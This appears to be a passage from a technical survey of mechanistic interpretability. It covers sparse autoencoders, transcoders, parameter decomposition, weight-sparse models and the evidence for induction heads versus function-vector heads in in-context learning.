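Gorton found the missing curve detectors using sparse autoencoders, which search for the directions of features in superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) had earlier tested sparse autoencoders in detail on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

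The method takes in a large sample of activation vectors and produces a dictionary of directions. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = b_d + W_d f .$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The columns are held at length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the columns long. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

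They had first tried to train language models without superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a text always contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the model has no superposition.

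Bricken and colleagues had no list of true features to compare the dictionary with, so they had to use indirect evidence. They examined the texts that activated each feature and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The second check is fairly independent, because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output. They also looked for a single number for judging whether an autoencoder had worked, but found no satisfactory one.

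Researchers can run the method on very large models. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. When the researchers raised the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the dictionary is complete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer. GPT-4 then performed only as well as it would have after about 10% of its training.

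Larger dictionaries also tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, a problem known as feature splitting. The penalty helps explain why. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for closing brackets and for CSS, a language for styling web pages. On a closing bracket in CSS, both have a strength of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature halfway between them can represent the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has enough room, the autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by adding a feature for this combination, even if the model has only the two general ones.

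### Right answers from a different mechanism

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output through a wide layer of sparse features, so analysts can follow how features in one layer contribute to features in the next without working through the original neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. Anthropic's attribution graphs come from replacements of this kind.

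In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) wrote that he had underappreciated how radical a change it was to move from dictionaries of activations to transcoders. A dictionary that represents activations awkwardly is inconvenient, but a transcoder can mislead an analyst about how the model works, because it can give the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's.

Olah showed this with a network that computes absolute values exactly, using two ReLU neurons per input as in the earlier toy models. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost perfectly. He then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder memorised this input by developing a feature that responded specifically to it and produced the whole answer at once, whereas the original network treats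 it like any other input.

An invented example shows the difference. Let $p$ be the repeated input, and suppose the memorising feature adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$$

to the output. For $x = p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original network gives (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature on its own gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because all three outputs now depend on the first input.

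In Olah's experiments, features that memorise an input formed when that input was repeated and there was strong pressure to use few features. Memorising the input needs only one active feature, while the ordinary solution needs three. These conditions are plausible because large text collections contain many repeated passages.

Olah's proposed remedy compares the Jacobians of the two networks. A network's Jacobian is a table showing how much each output responds to a small change in each input. When he added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, though some other features were still slightly distorted. He doubted that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small, irrelevant responses to the Jacobian. He also asked readers to treat the note as preliminary.

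The transcoders in this experiment replaced a single layer. A replacement that covers several layers has more ways to depart from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that performs true-or-false operations in several steps. The cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. The toy model does not show how often this happens in language models, but it gives a reason to doubt a traced circuit that looks shallow.

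### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead of using a separate replacement network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three aims for the parts: they should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each should be as simple as possible. In their version, every part was as large as the entire model, so the method was practical only for toy models.

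Later versions divide each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, $V_c$, and writes along one direction of its output, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons. The method takes the model and a sample of its training data, and produces a set of subcomponents and a second network that estimates which subcomponents are necessary for each token.

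In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith tested decomposition on a transformer that should contain an induction circuit. The model had two attention layers with one head each. A special token appeared at a random place in each sequence and again at the end, and the model had to output the token that had followed it the first time. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any one of 128 tokens.

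The decomposition also helped explain the first step. The first layer's key matrix aligns each token with the position that follows it, so the next token can attend to its predecessor. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the query, attention to the predecessor fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The decomposed model's first-layer attention still differed noticeably from the original's, although its final output was almost the same.

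### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete four-layer language model, leaving only its embedding and unembedding matrices whole. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They also made the test for unneeded subcomponents stricter. For each token, the second network gives every subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the subcomponent's contribution by some number $m$ between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must therefore stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every allowed combination.

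This requirement excludes some misleading explanations. If two subcomponents change a logit by +5 and −5, removing both has no effect, so a simple ablation would suggest that neither matters. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data by giving every training example its own subcomponent, because the subcomponents for other examples may also be on and would make the output wrong.

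Nobody can try every combination, so the researchers used random ones and also searched for the most damaging ones with an optimisation procedure, which they call an adversary. The decomposition ended up with 9,972 active subcomponents, of which a token needs about 205 on average. How well it reproduced the model depended on which of them were on:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training after which the original model had the same loss |
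|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the increases in loss, though numerically small, undo much of what the model learned in training. The adversary also revealed a serious weakness by finding combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that completely change the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and changed outputs, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues did not think that perfect robustness was necessary, since an adversary can exploit accidental noise in unused parts of the network, but they did not know how much robustness was enough.

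One of their examples shows how much the choice of test matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket when all the others were turned off, but the same 14 failed completely when the adversary could turn some of the others back on. A graph that passed this stricter test had 162 subcomponents, though it was for a closely related prediction, the same bracket directly after "u". An analyst who used only the simpler test would have found a small circuit that left out most of the computation.

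### How it compares with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model. When they increased the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all the additional ones. Of the features in the smaller dictionary, 57% had more than one close match in the larger one, which is evidence of splitting. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

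They then replaced all four MLP layers at once. The best transcoders trained on each layer's original input raised the loss by only 0.18 when given that input. But when each layer instead received the slightly wrong output of the replacements before it, the loss rose by about 3. A faithful copy of a layer should not depend so heavily on where its input comes from. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition, so it was more stable than these transcoders but less accurate on the original inputs. These comparisons come from the developers of parameter decomposition and cover one small model.

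Transcoders were more reproducible than the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model twice from different random starting points and compared each subcomponent with its closest match in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, up from about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure how much this matters, since a network might have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the subcomponents are a poor basis for testing universality, because even two descriptions of the same network differ.

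The decomposition did show that several heads shared an attention computation, which an analysis of individual heads could miss. One head in the model attended mainly to the previous token, like the first half of an induction circuit. But a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent produced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention. Accounts of induction treat the previous-token head as one component, whereas in this model it was only the clearest part of the shared computation.

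### Decomposing only part of a model

Decomposing a model only on inputs of interest takes less computation. Christensen and Smith tried this on GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing a few of them made the model less likely to name the right sport. Decomposing the model on two sentences gives little evidence of what the subcomponents do on other text.

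Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, addressed this by training on ordinary text at the same time. Each matrix has an extra part that contains everything not needed for the target inputs. This part is always on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the target inputs, so the subcomponents have to handle those inputs alone. On Braun and colleagues' 100-input toy model, the method recovered exactly the three chosen mechanisms in about a fifth of the training steps.

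Vigouroux and Sharkey had no known correct decomposition of the four-layer language model to compare against, so they checked whether the method gave consistent results. They targeted two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starts agreed closely, especially on input directions. They then compared a joint decomposition of both lines with separate decompositions of each. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions, and 32 of those had a strong match in both.

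Agreement of this kind rules out random results, but not a shared error or a coarse description. On the same two lines, the full decomposition used 1,708 subcomponents. The targeted version needs far fewer partly because it can merge computations that always occur together in the target data, so its subcomponents are not simply a subset of the full set.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a broader target, extracting everything the model uses to predict CSS code. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on other languages.

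The researchers also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. They swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Other predictions barely changed, even where "np" or "pd" appeared in unrelated contexts. Swapping is a more convincing test than deletion, because training never optimised for swaps and the researchers predicted a specific new behaviour. But this test covered only two short, memorised phrases, and the model is tiny compared with commercial systems.

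### Training models to be readable

Researchers can train networks that are easier to read, instead of finding better ways to read ordinary ones. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which an analyst can follow individually. Bricken and colleagues had rejected a different approach, which limited the number of active neurons rather than the number of connections.

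Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with the rest fixed at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Sparser weights made the models less capable, although larger models offered a better trade-off. The researchers could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

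A readable model is not much help if people use a different one, so Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary model at each layer. An analyst could then identify a feature in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the ordinary model. Their results for bridges were preliminary. A bridge also needs checking, because two models can have matching activations at each layer and still compute them differently, as happened with Olah's transcoder.

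*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on sparse models but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Pruning could produce such circuits because it favors any small set of components that does the task, whether or not the full model relies on them. It also tests the circuit with the removed components set only to their average values. In Bushnaq and colleagues' bracket example, a circuit passed a lenient test of this kind but failed the stricter one.

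### What a known answer proves

The most direct way to test an interpretability method is to apply it to a network whose algorithm is known for certain. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Their examples included programs that sort a list, count how often tokens occur and check whether brackets match. A researcher can run the method on the compiled transformer and compare the result with the program.

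If a method fails on a compiled network, it cannot be reliable in general. Success is harder to interpret, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. For example, they have no leftovers from earlier stages of training and no competing solutions to the same problem. Redwood used causal scrubbing on a two-layer model trained on ordinary text and found plenty of this kind of untidiness.

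Trained toy models are more realistic, but their designers know only the task for certain, not the algorithm that training produced. For example, Bhagat and colleagues showed that Braun and colleagues' 100-input model gained its advantage from an accidental mixing of the inputs, not from computing 100 separate functions. Parameter decomposition had appeared to succeed on this model, dividing its input matrix into the expected 100 parts, one per input, but that result did not reveal the mixing.

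Toy models can be more useful for showing what a particular error looks like. Vigouroux and Sharkey worried that their method might miss backup mechanisms because it keeps as few parts as possible. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a number, and randomly switched off one layer or the other during training so that each learned to do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They could detect this because removing a subcomponent whose duplicate was missing did little damage in the full model but much more in the extracted circuit. When they applied the same test to the CSS decomposition, they found preliminary signs of missing duplicates there too. Anyone who used that decomposition to remove an ability from the model might leave a backup in place.

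After using his subspace method on models with a known answer, Schiffman applied it to six pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method keeps the directions in the activations that both vary the most and have the most effect on the output. In the four-state task, he could compare the dynamics he recovered with the true transition probabilities. In the language models, he studied subject-verb agreement and found a single direction that, when reversed, made the models use singular verbs for plural subjects and vice versa. This confirms that the direction controls agreement, but there were no true dynamics to compare it with, so the test doesn't show how the models work out whether a subject is singular or plural.

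## Induction heads in large language models

Researchers have tested the induction head in larger models more thoroughly than any other circuit from toy transformers. Three months after Anthropic's work on two-layer models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might supply most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. The proposal covers looser matching as well as the literal copying seen in small models, which complete A B … A with B. A large model might complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* are only similar to A and B. For example, A\* and A might be the same word in French and English.

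### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of the text in its prompt to improve its predictions. One way to measure it is through few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and researchers usually measure the model's accuracy on a new one. This sense of "in-context learning" became popular with GPT-3.

Olsson and colleagues used the other meaning, which is that loss falls as a text goes on. They compared the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of many texts:

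$$\text{gain} = \text{Loss}(50) - \text{Loss}(500).$$

The loss uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it cannot show which abilities improved.

### From mechanism to behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads partly by their weights, using key composition with a previous-token head and positive eigenvalues. This kind of analysis is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must do two things:

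- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The score is the average share of its attention that goes there.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

As in the 2021 tests, random tokens rule out heads that merely attend to words that could plausibly come next.

Anyone can apply this definition to a model without analysing its weights. Tom Lieberum used it to find candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. But a high score does not identify the circuit behind it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of the alternative circuit that Elhage and colleagues had mentioned, which uses position vectors in the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and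 attends there. The earlier head's output therefore feeds into the induction head's queries instead of its keys.

Both parts of the definition are necessary because a search based only on attention would count some heads that don't copy as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right place but lower the logit of the token there. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites later work that explains copy suppression as a separate mechanism.

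### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Their small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. Their six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed near that level for the rest of training. In the small models, the change came earlier, at around 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump, the only place where the loss began to fall faster instead of more slowly. One-layer models showed none of this. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change.

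Changes in individual predictions also pointed to induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", a name that had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

The final gain was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. Few-shot learning, by contrast, generally improves with model size, as the original work on GPT-3 reported. This was an early sign that the final gain and few-shot performance might not measure the same thing.

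### Smeared keys

Induction heads could form at the same time as the gain without causing it. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier to learn. In the modified models, a key can contain information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, because each head $h$ mixes neighbouring keys:

$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

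The model learns a number $\alpha^h$ for each head, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is close to 0, the key at each position is almost entirely the previous token's key. In the sequence A B … A, the last A then matches the position of B, so a single head can find B and copy it.

One-layer models with these smeared keys went through the phase change. Two-layer models with them went through it earlier than ordinary models trained in the same way, so the training schedule alone cannot explain when it happens. Smeared keys help with any computation that depends on a token's predecessor, so the experiment does not test induction heads alone. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models could have other mechanisms. They tried smeared keys only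 in models with one or two layers.

### Ablations in small models

Olsson and colleagues got their strongest evidence from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain depended on induction heads. Removing any one of most other heads appeared to increase it. They explained the increase by noting that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Suppose the losses at positions 50 and 500 are 3.0 and 2.6, and removing a head raises them to 3.3 and 2.7 because the context makes up for more of the damage later in the text. The model has become worse at both positions, but its gain, the difference between the two losses, has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

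Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input to MLP neurons and disrupt them even if the head had no meaningful role. Ablating one of several redundant heads can also understate its importance, as it can in attention-only models.

The researchers did not run ablations on their full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the computation needed to test each head grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Testing every head in the 13-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 10,000 times as much computation as in the 13-million-parameter one.

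Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in two-layer models, published alongside the original work. He replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple rule for matching one token preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and extending the rule to also match two tokens added 10 percentage points.

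### Heads that translate and match patterns

The largest model Olsson and colleagues studied has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They gave examples of heads in it that met the behavioural definition but also did something more abstract.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 (the paper gives both) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

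Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model predicted each next word, the translation head attended to the word with the same meaning in an earlier version, moving back and forth where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

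Researchers tested a pattern-matching head on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit, which made four categories. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier positions from the correct category, compared with the 25% expected if it spread attention evenly over four equally common categories. It often ignored an earlier line with the same animal if the other word was of the wrong kind.

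These examples show that one head can do both literal and abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same operation becomes more abstract when earlier layers supply more abstract representations. They could not check this in the weights, and a few selected heads are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and the claim that they account for most of it:

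| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

They based the argument for large models partly on continuity. All the models with more than one layer went through a similar change, and nothing in the measurements suggested that a different mechanism took over at some size. But they named several reasons for caution:

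- They had 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model. Two changes are more likely to appear simultaneous when the snapshots are far apart.
- The phase change might be the point at which models learn to combine heads across layers. Induction heads and other mechanisms could then form together. Large models have more heads and so more room for such mechanisms, and the researchers considered this the most compelling alternative.
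- A constant gain could hide a change of mechanism. The loss at position 50 continues to fall during training, so maintaining the same gain requires ever more difficult predictions, perhaps by new means.

They therefore thought the case was better for the time of the phase change than for the end of training.

### Ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two much larger models and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages on other text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

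One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. Another used four labels for pairs of words from particular categories, such as a fruit and an animal. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 10 examples in the prompt for the letter task and 20 for the word task. Guessing would give 50% on the letter task and 25% on the word task.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
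|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On a hate-speech task, the effect did not clearly differ from that of removing random heads.

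In a further experiment, the researchers left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern that induction should produce. In the word task, a token could not attend to any token that directly followed an earlier one of its own category. This usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it often hurt more, perhaps because the blocked heads still wrote information from the wrong tokens.

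These results show that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning in models far larger than the toy transformers, but not that induction is the reason, because such heads might also do something else. Blocking the induction pattern narrows the possibilities, but it also cuts the heads off from the example labels, which another mechanism might need. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that they had identified the heads only by behaviour and that other mechanisms might contribute.

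### Function-vector heads

The main rival explanation comes from function vectors, which two other research groups had discovered. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers extract it from the outputs of certain attention heads while the model processes examples of the task. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performs the task.

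Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. To score a head as a function-vector head, they:

1. averaged its output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task,
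2. shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and
3. inserted the average output and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

In seven models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score included none of the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

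Some induction heads also score highly as function-vector heads, so an ablation experiment can overstate how much induction heads contribute to few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top-scoring heads of each kind, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. They then removed induction heads but spared any in the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

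The results were different for the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads, so the small-model result from Olsson and colleagues did not fully hold even in small pretrained models.

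This explains part of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds of head. The choice of tasks may explain more of it. In an antonym task, the right answer usually appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head cannot copy it. When the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", both appear in every set of examples, and a head that finds a similar example can copy its label.

Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule also has a drawback. Their experiment shows that few-shot learning in larger models can do without heads that specialise in induction. But if a head uses induction as one step in producing a function vector, the rule excludes it from the induction ablation, so its contribution isn't counted as induction.

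### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

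Olsson and colleagues had warned that a gain could stay constant even if the mechanism behind it changed. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards, which is consistent with induction providing an early, simple version of few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt offered two explanations. They prefer the explanation that induction helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which gradually replaces it. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall because they perform several functions. This is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

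One way to test the first explanation is to prevent induction from developing and see whether function-vector heads still form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that could help. It masks the loss on tokens that induction would predict correctly, so training doesn't reward inductive copying. The paper applies this method to models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to study more abstract kinds of in-context learning separately.

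### Copying words instead of tokens

The original induction head copies one token at a time, which is awkward for translation because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looked for more abstract induction heads in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

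Their test uses words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. The researchers record each head's output just before the word should reappear. They insert this output at the same position in a prompt that lacks the earlier copy and ends with "w", and measure how much more likely "ax" becomes. A head that makes "ax" more likely has probably carried information about the whole word. For comparison, they score token-copying heads by how much they raise the probability of the next token in a random sequence.

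The two rankings had few top heads in common. Token heads attended to the next token, as expected, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models often store information about a word's meaning. Removing each kind had different effects in Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |
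| Copying nonsense tokens | little effect | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. The separation between the two kinds of copying was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

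In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues tested what the concept heads carry by taking the outputs of 80 of them while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word's meaning. In translation, the concept heads therefore seem to provide the meaning, while the function-vector heads provide the task.

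These findings support the idea that large models use a more abstract form of induction, but they are evidence against the stronger suggestion that the heads that copy random tokens generally perform it too. Olsson and colleagues' translation head met the definition based on random tokens, but in these four models, most of the important concept heads were not among the leading token heads. Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B started out as token heads during training. This resembles Yin and Steinhardt's result, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

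### How much copying depends on particular heads

Recent work suggests that even literal copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in all eight small public models it examined. In three of these models (OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), removing the strongest induction head reduced performance on a synthetic copying task significantly more than removing random heads did. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, where other induction heads may have compensated for the removed one, as they did in Singh and colleagues' toy models.

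In each case, removing the MLP in the same layer reduced copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An attention-only account therefore leaves out components that copying depends on in these models, although this doesn't show that the MLP carries out induction, because an MLP has many functions.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) changed the architecture instead, giving models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component for copying from earlier text. In a test on sequences of 128 random tokens, the rest of the model had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The modified models also copied random sequences better. This result suggests that induction heads form largely because copying is useful, and that fewer develop when another component can copy. So many language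 models may therefore have induction heads more because they share an architecture and a need to copy than because the circuit is inevitable.

### What remains of the hypothesis

The original claim holds up well in small attention-only models, where ablation shows that induction heads account for nearly all of the fall in loss over the course of a text. In larger models, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations support the claim that induction heads contribute to this fall, but not that they account for most of it. The advantage of induction heads over function-vector heads on this measure also shrinks as models get larger.

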